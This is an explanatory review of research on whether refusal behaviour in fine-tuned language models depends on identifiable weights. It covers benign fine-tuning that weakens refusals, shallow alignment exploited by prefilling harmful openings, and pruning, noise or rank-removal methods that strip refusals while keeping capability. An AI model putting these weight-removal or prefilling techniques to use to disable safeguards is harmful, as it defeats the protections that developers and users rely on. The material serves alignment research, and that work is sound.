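# Can safe behaviour in fine-tuned language models be tied to specific parameters?

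## Weights, fine-tuning and the claim that safety has a location

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. What it learns in training is stored in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that it multiplies and adds in its calculations. Even a small model has billions of them. Companies that release chat models train them further to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud, and this training also works by changing weights. This raises the question of which weights the refusals depend on.

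Several research groups have concluded that safe behaviour depends on a small, identifiable set of weights. Others have repeated the search with different data and found a different set, or have held the supposed safety weights fixed during fine-tuning and seen refusals weaken anyway. Nearly all of this work uses open models with roughly 1 to 32 billion weights. The search requires access to the weights, which the makers of the strongest models do not publish.

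### What the weights are

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The program first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to every vector in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" for each token, compares it with the "keys" of the tokens before it, and mixes in those tokens' "values" in proportion to the match. The second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's vector separately.

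The weights are arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), a layer in the style of Meta's Llama models has seven matrices: four for attention (query, key, value and output) and three for the MLP (gate, up and down). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's 8-billion-weight model, which has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and an inner MLP width of 14,336. Each MLP matrix therefore has about 59 million weights, and the four attention matrices have about 42 million in total. This makes about 218 million weights per layer, four fifths of them in the MLP.

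Researchers look for safety in a model at different scales. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes searches for single weights, for neurons (each one row or column of a weight matrix) and for whole layers. Some papers use "neuron" for a single weight, which makes their results easy to misread.

### How a base model becomes an aligned one

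*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) makes public every stage of one model family's training, so the process is unusually easy to follow. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two much shorter stages follow, one on selected material and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but has had no systematic training in how to handle a user's request.

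Post-training turns the pretrained model into an aligned model that tries to be helpful and refuses harmful requests. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, this has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts probability towards the better one. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and strengthens those that score well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the first two steps and reports 2.1 million examples for the first and 150,000 pairs for the second. Most of this data is unrelated to harm. The safety dataset CoCoNot, for instance, supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million examples.

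*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how each training stage affected safety in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the base model gave substantive harmful help in 39.0% of its answers. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.0%, preference tuning raised it, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 3.9% in the finished Instruct model. All these stages adjust the same matrices that hold the model's grammar and arithmetic, and none adds a separate safety component. If safety does have its own place in those matrices, training put it there without anyone designing it.

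### What fine-tuning and LoRA change

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to suit it to some job. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights before and $\Delta\theta$ for the update, the fine-tuned model has weights $\theta + \Delta\theta$. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the usual objective as

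$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where $u_i$ is a user's message, $s_i$ the standing instructions that precede it and $a_i$ the desired answer. In words: find the update that makes the desired answers most probable. If the dataset contains no harmful requests, nothing in this formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse them.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Many practitioners prefer low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which keeps the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, giving $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they have only 131,072 trainable numbers. The product $BA$ is still as large as $W_0$ and can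 alter every entry of it, although the low rank restricts the pattern of the change. LoRA also restricts which matrices change, and Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, not the MLP.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its refusals. They trained two chat models for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share that received the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Deliberately harmful training data raised that share to 80% or more in both models, but the Alpaca result is more puzzling because that data was not meant to weaken refusals.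 Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not test which was responsible.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger measurement, covering 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, made using five harmless datasets. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests for which a model produces what the request asks for, rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it started at 0.7% and rose to between 34% and 59% after LoRA training on general instruction data, depending on the dataset and the random seed. After training on school mathematics or medical exam questions, it stayed between 0.3% and 1.4%.

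Their experiments do show that contrast between kinds of data, but it doesn't always hold. The mathematics set, GSM8K, raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in another of their models, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss after LoRA training on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Cao and colleagues found barely affected. Since the model and dataset are the same, something else in the set-up must account for the difference. Chance also affects the results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, evaluated 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that harmfulness had risen in all of them, but in the most extreme case the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed. They also retrained a model on the same questions with answers it had generated itself, and most of the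 damage went away. This suggests that the content of the new data, more than the mechanics of training, causes the damage.

Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the aligned model's internal vectors, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all of them, including models that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the vectors for harmful and harmless requests had moved closer together, and more so in models whose refusals had weakened more. The fine-tuned models therefore still contained the information that a request was harmful, even though they refused less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a compatible mechanism, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts a routing step on the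 output side that turns this information into a refusal. The probe results alone do not establish this mechanism, because a probe detects what information a model's states contain, not how the model uses it.

### What a location would be good for

Researchers look for safety in particular weights mainly because they hope to freeze them. A company could then fine-tune a model for its own purposes while the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Li and colleagues call this a central motivation of the field.

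Knowing which parameters safe behaviour depends on would also make it possible to monitor them. The probe of Cao and colleagues already does something similar, though it reads the model's internal vectors rather than individual weights. Applied just before the model starts to answer, it ranks fine-tuned versions of a model by how much their refusals have weakened, without any answers being generated.

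A third use is repair. In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) subtract an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned counterpart, layer by layer, and treat the difference as marking the directions that alignment training used. They then project each layer's LoRA update onto those directions and delete the update if it lies far from its projection. The method needs no retraining, but it depends on the assumption that distance from those directions is what makes an update unsafe.

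An auditor could examine the weights as well as the model's answers. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest measuring brittleness by the size of the safety-critical part of the weights, because a smaller part would be easier to remove.

### Four claims that get run together

To say that safety "is located" in certain weights can mean any of the following.

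1. Some weights affect safety behaviour.
2. Few weights do.
3. Only those weights do.
4. Protecting those weights protects safety.

A toy model with three weights shows that these four claims are distinct. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let the model refuse whenever $w_1 w_2 h - w_3 > 0.5$. After training, $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $w_3 = 0$, so the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. Setting $w_1$ to zero stops the refusals and leaves the response to harmless requests unchanged. An experimenter might well report that one weight in three carries safety. But setting $w_2$ to zero has the same effect, so $w_1$ is not the only weight that refusal depends on. Freezing both weights does not preserve refusal if later training raises $w_3$ to 0.6, because the left-hand side then drops to 0.4 for harmful requests. A search that removes weights one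 at a time would have missed $w_3$, which was already zero. Real models need not behave like this, but anyone who argues from one of the four claims to the next has to rule it out.

Some weights clearly affect safety. The base and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 have the same architecture but different weights, and their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench differ tenfold.

The claim that few weights matter rests mainly on work by Wei and colleagues, who isolated about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models and found that removing them ended most refusals and modestly reduced ordinary performance. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is about 200 million. The experiment shows that removing a small set of weights is enough to break refusals, but it doesn't show that the remaining 97% have little to do with them.

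"Only those weights" can mean that no other weights matter for safety, or that these weights matter for nothing else. Both readings are disputed. Li and colleagues ran existing search methods on different sets of harmful prompts and found regions that only partly overlapped, which casts doubt on the idea of a single safety region. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues against the second reading.

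Practitioners care most about whether protecting specific weights keeps a model safe during fine-tuning, and the early evidence was discouraging. When Wei and colleagues froze the safety-relevant weights they had identified, refusals survived only very slight fine-tuning. Experiments by Cao and colleagues also hint that freezing weights may not be enough. Their LoRA runs changed only the attention matrices, so every MLP weight in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four fifths of each layer, kept its exact value. Harmful compliance still rose from under 1% to as much as 59%, so leaving any safety-relevant MLP weights unchanged was not sufficient to keep the model safe.

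### What "theoretical grounding" means

Ao and colleagues say that existing methods lack a rigorous theoretical foundation for linking safety to parameters. The criticism is fair, but it needs a definition of a theoretical foundation. A link between weights and behaviour has one if someone has stated a condition that implies the link, and if observations could show that the condition, or something that follows from it, is false. An experiment that removes parameters does not meet this standard on its own, because it is evidence about only one model and one set of prompts. It gives no reason to expect the same result in another model, and a different result there would not refute any stated condition.

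*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the right form. If safety is sensitive to changes along only $d$ of the $n$ independent directions in which the weights can move, a random update puts about $d/n$ of its squared length into those directions. With a thousand sensitive directions among 8 billion, that is one part in eight million. Harmless fine-tuning should therefore not affect safety, but it often does.

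Springer and colleagues answer with three conditions. Safety must be highly sensitive to weight changes along a few directions, which they identify using the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. Fine-tuning must initially change the weights almost entirely outside these directions. The curvature of the fine-tuning objective must then bend the path back towards them as training continues. From these assumptions, they derive that the loss of alignment at first grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. By "loss of alignment" they mean a fall in the probability the model gives to reference answers, which is related to refusal but not the same. Researchers can measure whether a given model's sensitivity is concentrated in this way and whether its loss of alignment grows as predicted. If the three conditions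 hold but the loss does not grow as predicted, the account is wrong about that model.

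## What counts as safety behaviour

Springer and colleagues track the probability of reference answers, Cao and colleagues count the harmful requests that a model fulfils, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) have GPT-4 grade replies from 1 to 5. A set of weights can strongly affect one of these measures and barely affect another. Let $S(\theta)$ be the score that a study uses, and let $\theta_{\setminus R}$ be the same weights with a set $R$ removed. The claim that $R$ carries safety means that $S(\theta)$ and $S(\theta_{\setminus R})$ differ substantially, so it is not definite until $S$ is specified.

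### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Researchers often estimate it by searching the replies for stock refusal phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Phrase matching ignores the rest of the reply, so the paper adds a second score from Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for harmful content.

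Other studies use a judge, a language model that reads the request and the reply and grades the harm. The SORRY-Bench judge checks whether the reply gives substantial help with the request, while StrongREJECT gives a score from 0 to 1 that also depends on how specific and relevant the help is. A reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing usable therefore scores low, as Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*.

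A third score needs no generated reply at all. For a request $x$ and a reference reply $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If $y$ is a safe reply, a rising loss means that the model has become less likely to give it. The loss changes smoothly as the weights change, whereas a count of refusals jumps, and this makes the loss convenient for estimating how much each weight matters.

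The last score compares the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. At each token position, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It registers any change, including one for the better.

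These scores can differ widely for the same reply. Suppose a user asks for an email that would trick someone into revealing a bank password, and the fine-tuned model replies, "I'm sorry for the wait. Sure, here is a step-by-step guide:" and stops.

| Score | Result (invented) | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | "I'm sorry" is present | safe |
| Judge with a loosely worded 1–5 scale | 5 | as harmful as possible |
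| Judge that requires specific help | close to 0 | harmless |
| Probability of the reference reply "I can't help with that." | down from 0.60 to 0.06, so the loss rises by 2.3 | less safe |
| Divergence at the word "Sure", with probability 0.90 in the tuned model and 0.01 in the aligned one | at least 3.8 | greatly changed |

The second row is realistic. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that language models prompted to act as judges tend to overrate empty promises of this kind, and that one judge consistently gave them the top score on its 1–5 scale.

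### Recognising harm, refusing and producing it

Cao and colleagues used probes to show that fine-tuned models can retain information that a request is harmful while refusing less often. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether recognising harm and refusing requests have different causes inside the model. They used two directions in the space of the model's internal vectors, one associated with harmful requests and the other with refusals. They "steered" the model by adding one of these directions to its vectors while it processed a harmless request.

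Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make the model refuse, so counting refusals alone would not have distinguished the two interventions. Zhao and colleagues distinguished them by appending a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions diverge most in the late layers, so the choice of layer also affects which one a search finds.

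Writing harmful content is a separate ability from refusing, explaining or detecting it, and Orgad and colleagues found that these four abilities depend on largely different weights.

Suppose a model has three switches: $r$ recognises harm, $g$ turns recognition into refusal, and $c$ enables the model to write harmful content. All three start at 1. The model refuses a harmful request if $rg = 1$ and produces harm if $c(1 - rg) = 1$. Testing recognition would identify only $r$, and counting refusals would identify $r$ and $g$. Turning off $c$ changes neither result, but only turning off $c$ guarantees that the model produces no harmful content whatever happens to the other switches. Freezing $r$ during fine-tuning would preserve recognition but would not stop $g$ from changing.

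### Safety as a choice between fulfilling and refusing

An unsafe model that can fulfil a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do so. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) argue that safety training teaches the model whether to fulfil or refuse a request, along with a few standard forms of refusal. They treat the choice as an implicit binary classification task. Their proposal is a narrower version of an older hypothesis about alignment in general, that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and alignment teaches it a format for talking to users.

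The hypothesis predicts a difference in internal vectors at every step of an answer. To test this, Li and Kim took harmful requests and added either the start of a refusal or the start of a compliant answer. The vectors for the request alone should lie closer to those for the request plus refusal in a safety-trained model, and closer to those for the request plus compliance in a model with only instruction training. They compared such models in three versions of Llama and found evidence for this pattern, with the safety-trained models' vectors clearly closer to refusal throughout the layers. They call this evidence necessary but not sufficient. A model that had merely learned to expect the words "Sorry, I can't" might also show the same pattern.

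The second prediction is that a small part of the model is enough to support the choice. Li and Kim looked for neurons whose activity varied more on safety prompts than on ordinary ones. Removing 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the rate of successful harmful requests from 18% to 84% when the model had no standing safety instructions, and lowered average accuracy on ordinary tasks by 1.3 percentage points. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% raised the rate from 29% to 93% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. They also report that freezing these units, along with some that serve both safety and utility, reduces the safety lost in fine-tuning.

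If the hypothesis is right, the region could conceivably be as small as one weight. A two-way choice can depend on a single threshold. If the model refuses when some internal quantity $z$ exceeds $b$, raising $b$ far enough would end every refusal. But computing $z$ means working out what the user wants and whether it is dangerous, which may draw on most of what the model knows about language. Li and Kim's own results fit this, since they classify most units as serving both safety and utility, and they conclude that safety relies on the small subset but isn't built from it alone.

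Dividing replies into refusals and harmful answers also leaves out those that are neither plain refusals nor harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards answers that explain the dangers of a request, give general information and point to useful resources, but withhold anything directly usable for harm. A model that does this well may have a high compliance rate and a low harmfulness score.

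### How far into the answer alignment reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a follow-up to the 2023 fine-tuning work, that alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate, the share of instructions for which GPT-4 judged the answer harmful, fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal once it was given the opening.

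They also measured the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

A product of probabilities explains how a model can look safe and still behave like this. For a harmful answer $h$,

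$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose alignment cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0005 and leaves the second at 0.8. The probability of the whole answer then drops from 0.4 to 0.0004. A score based on the whole answer improves a thousandfold, although the model's behaviour after the first token hasn't changed.

Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People don't naturally write examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely generates a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the training objective also contributes, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so the weights that produce them receive a stronger training signal.

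The depth of safety alignment changes with the training method. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the harmful rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with standard preference tuning in three models. The staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and the gain persisted between positions 20 and 100. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to assess the request before deciding, the divergence spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. Shallow alignment therefore results from particular training methods, and a region found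 in a shallowly aligned model may not have a counterpart in another model.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In some of them, an early internal signal can predict whether the model will refuse, but in others the signal can be lost before the answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a probe on the internal vector at the first thinking token of four open models. It predicted refusal or compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random refused case above a random fulfilled one, so 0.5 is guessing. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking. By contrast, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found partly aligned reasoning models in which the internal refusal signal stays high during the reasoning and drops sharply at its end.

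A model can recognise harmful content late in a response even if its safety training controls only the start of its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at different points in a response. The later the marker was inserted, the more clearly the model's internal vectors at that marker separated harmful from harmless content.

None of this shows how many weights are involved. A transformer applies the same matrices at every token position, so a change confined to five tokens of output could come from a few weights or from millions. The finding does suggest that the necessary change in behaviour is small, because the base model can already complete a refusal. It also affects how to search for the relevant weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal to explain a burglary, which Qi, Panda and colleagues use as an example, has 325 tokens, and the first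 five make up only 1.5% of a loss averaged over all of them. A search based on that average may find weights that help write a fluent apology along with those that determine whether the model makes one.

The finding can help preserve safety during fine-tuning without locating or freezing any parameters. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a harmless dialogue-summarisation dataset, the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they also penalised changes to the model's predictions, most strongly on the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 3.2% and the summaries scored almost as well.

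Both accounts concern one request and one reply. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by taking actions such as running commands, and it can do harm without receiving a harmful request. For example, a user might ask it to free up disk space, and on the fortieth step it might delete the only backup. To avoid this, the agent has to notice a danger midway through legitimate work. The weights that matter for opening an answer with "I cannot" may contribute little to this ability.

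### Scores that move with the measuring instrument

Even with single requests, a model's safety score depends heavily on the scoring method. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks and scored all the replies with each benchmark's method. For one prompt set, the average unsafe rate was 0.97 under its own scorer, 0.45 under StrongREJECT's and 0.12 under JailbreakBench's. Changing the scorer shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though this held for only eight of the 13 models.

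The top and bottom of the model ranking changed little between set-ups. The ranking was least stable for models fine-tuned on specialist material, which region studies most need to compare. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 rank positions depending on the set-up. Li and Kim give a simpler example. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a general instruction dataset, its harmful rate on HEx-PHI was 37.2% when judged by GPT-4 and 60% when judged by Llama Guard.

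Fraser and colleagues found that replies labelled "fulfilled" on SORRY-Bench can differ widely in toxicity. When two fine-tuned models were asked to write insults, both replies received the label, but one was nearly harmless, with a toxicity score of 0.04 out of 1, and the other scored 0.90. In another case, a single model refused a hateful request on one attempt and fulfilled it on the next, an inconsistency that running each prompt only once can miss.

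Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran the largest test of fine-tuning itself. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, each with about 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets using four LoRA set-ups, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the school mathematics set GSM8K, its final harmfulness rate was well below the starting model's on SORRY-Bench prompts but above it on one of the other prompt sets. Differences in measurement could therefore partly explain the disagreement between *RefusalGuard* and Cao and colleagues about this model and dataset.

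The results also depended on which judge scored the responses. In the smallest Llama model, Llama Guard's harmfulness scores fell between the first and last pass over a general instruction dataset, while the SORRY-Bench judge's compliance scores rose overall.

Some of the apparent harm reflected lost capability. ARC, one of the five datasets, consists of science questions with single-letter answers. After training on it, the most accurate version of the 4-billion-weight Qwen model had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read replies from models trained this way and found many single-character replies to safety questions, many of which Llama Guard had marked as unsafe. They recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, alongside any safety score.

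Phrase matching can cause the same error in a search for safety weights. If removing a set of weights leaves a model unable to form sentences, its replies no longer contain "I'm sorry". Phrase matching then counts each reply as an answer to a harmful request, and the search misidentifies weights the model needs to write English as safety weights.

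## How researchers define and search for safety regions

A search for a safety region involves four choices: what counts as a unit, how to score each unit, which prompts and responses to calculate the scores on, and how high a unit must score to belong to the region. If $I_i(D)$ is the score of unit $i$ on identification dataset $D$ and $\tau$ is the cut-off, the region is

$$R = \{\, i : I_i(D) \ge \tau \,\}.$$

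A ranking always has a top 1%, so this procedure returns a region for any model, even one with no safety training. Showing that the region is related to safety requires a further test. Li, Su and colleagues propose three requirements: changing the region must change safety behaviour, the change must not affect other abilities, and different identification datasets must lead to the same region. Most studies test the first two.

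### Scoring a single weight

Wei and colleagues took two scores from work on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the weights that score as least useful. They used them to look for the individual weights, which they call "neurons", that rank highest when the model refuses.

The first score, SNIP, estimates how much the loss on a refusal would change if a weight became zero. Treat the loss $L$ as a function of one weight $w$, with all others fixed. For a change $\delta$ in that weight, Taylor's theorem gives

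$$L(w+\delta) = L(w) + \delta\,\frac{dL}{dw} + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\frac{d^2L}{dw^2} + \dots$$

Setting the weight to zero means $\delta = -w$, so

$$L(0) - L(w) = -w\,\frac{dL}{dw} + \frac{w^2}{2}\,\frac{d^2L}{dw^2} - \dots$$

Keeping only the first term and ignoring its sign gives the score $|w \cdot dL/dw|$. This score takes little compute because one calculation, the same one that training performs at every step, gives the gradient $dL/dw$ for every weight at once. Deleting weights one at a time to measure their effects would take 7 billion trials in a 7-billion-weight model.

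The estimate can be badly wrong where the loss curves. If $L = (w-1)^2/2$ and training has brought $w$ to 1, the gradient and the score are both zero, yet deleting the weight would raise the loss by 0.5. Positive and negative scores can also cancel when averaged across examples, so Wei and colleagues take the absolute value of each example's score first. If a weight of 2 has gradients of +0.3 and −0.3 on two refusals, the average gradient is zero, but the average absolute score is 0.6.

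Ignoring the sign has a drawback too. A weight that supports refusals and one that hinders them get the same score if deleting them would change the loss by the same amount in opposite directions. A weight that is already zero, like $w_3$ in the earlier toy model, always scores zero.

The second score, Wanda, needs no gradient. A row of a weight matrix computes $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, so deleting $W_{ij}$ changes that output by $-W_{ij}x_j$. Over all the tokens of the responses, the size of the change is

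$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$. For a single weight this is exact, but it covers only the immediate output of one matrix. A weight of 0.5 on an input of norm 8 scores 4 and outranks a weight of 2 on an input of norm 1, even if nothing later in the model depends on what the first weight contributes. SNIP would give that first weight a score of zero. In words, SNIP estimates a weight's effect on the probability of the refusal, while Wanda measures how much signal passes through the weight as the model writes it.

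Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, start from the same expansion but assume a different change. For any small change in the weights, a safety measure $S$ changes by about $\sum_i (\partial S/\partial\theta_i)\,\Delta\theta_i$. SNIP amounts to setting $\Delta\theta_i = -\theta_i$, which suits deletion. To estimate how far a weight would move in fine-tuning, they use the spread $\sigma(\theta_i)$ of weight values instead, and call the result Expected Safety Impact (ESI):

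$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

A saved model holds only one value for each weight, so the spread has to be measured across a group of weights. Experiments are needed to show whether this spread predicts how far each weight actually moves.

They also replace the loss, defining $S$ as the average probability that a judge model, Llama Guard 3, assigns to the model's own answers being safe. $S$ therefore reflects how the model answers rather than the probability it assigns to one reference refusal. Choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so they replace each chosen token with a smooth mixture of tokens during the calculation.

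Qi, Wu and colleagues compared the scores by adding random noise to the 1% of weights that each ranked highest. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, adding noise to the weights ESI selected raised the requests' success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 15.3% to 59.1%. The rate was 37.6% with SNIP's selection, 36.8% with Wanda's and 15.6% with randomly chosen weights. The test favours ESI, since noise changes weights, while SNIP estimates the effect of deleting them.

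### Subtracting what ordinary tasks need

Wei and colleagues calculated their safety scores on 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench and kept another 100 for testing. The responses were Llama-2-7B-Chat's own refusals, used either in full or cut to the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". The short version focuses on the few tokens where alignment changes this model's predictions most.

A weight can score high on refusals without being specific to safety, because the model also needs general language ability to write a refusal. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring weights from Llama-2-7B-Chat, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is no better than guessing, which would score about 0.375 because three of the tasks offer two choices and three offer four.

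Their remedy is to score every weight a second time on ordinary instructions, after filtering out those related to safety. Let $S^s(q)$ be the top $q$% of weights in each row by safety score and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$% by utility score. The region is the set difference

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p).$$

Suppose a row has ten weights. Numbers 2, 5 and 9 score highest for safety, and numbers 5, 7 and 9 score highest for utility. Removing the top three utility weights from the safety group leaves only number 2 in the safety region. If number 2 ranks fourth for utility, removing the top four instead would leave the region empty, so the region depends heavily on the cut-offs for both safety and utility.

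With the subtraction, deleting less than 3% of the weights brought the success rate of harmful requests close to 100% in all three test conditions, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. In the two conditions that also involved an attack on the model, deleting less than 1% was enough, and accuracy stayed above 0.53. The limit of 0.5 still allows a substantial loss of accuracy, since a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove about two fifths of the model's margin over guessing.

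Ranking within rows also limits what this method can show about where safety weights are concentrated. Before the subtraction, every row of every matrix contributes the same share of its weights, so any differences between parts of the model can come only from the subtraction. Wei and colleagues found that the top safety and utility weights overlap less in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, so the subtraction leaves relatively more MLP weights in the region.

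### Directions within a matrix, and LoRA weights

A safety region can also consist of directions in a matrix's output rather than individual entries. Wei and colleagues look for the important directions in each matrix with a method they call ActSVD. They record the inputs $X$ that reach a matrix $W$ while the model gives its refusals, compute the outputs $WX$, and apply singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the output lies along each. If the columns of $U$ are the leading directions, the projection $\Pi = UU^\top$ keeps the part of any output that lies along them and discards the rest. Each direction $v$ corresponds to a piece $vv^\top W$ of the matrix, which they call a rank.

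Subtraction here means removing

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi_u)\,\Pi_s\,W,$$

where $\Pi_s$ projects onto the leading safety directions and $\Pi_u$ onto the leading utility directions. Take a matrix with two outputs, a safety direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a utility direction of $(1, 0)$. The output $(3, 4)$ lies entirely along the safety direction. Stripping out its utility part leaves $(0, 4)$ to remove, and the modified matrix produces $(3, 0)$.

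Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in this way, about 2.5%, greatly weakened refusals. In one case, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 71% of the harmful requests even with its standing safety instructions, while its accuracy was still 0.58. Without the projection, deleting only the largest direction in refusals reduced accuracy to 0.38, roughly the level of guessing, evidently because the model needs that direction for any text.

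The figures of 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks measure different things. The piece $vv^\top W$ generally has non-zero entries throughout the matrix, so removing 2.5% of the ranks can change every weight.

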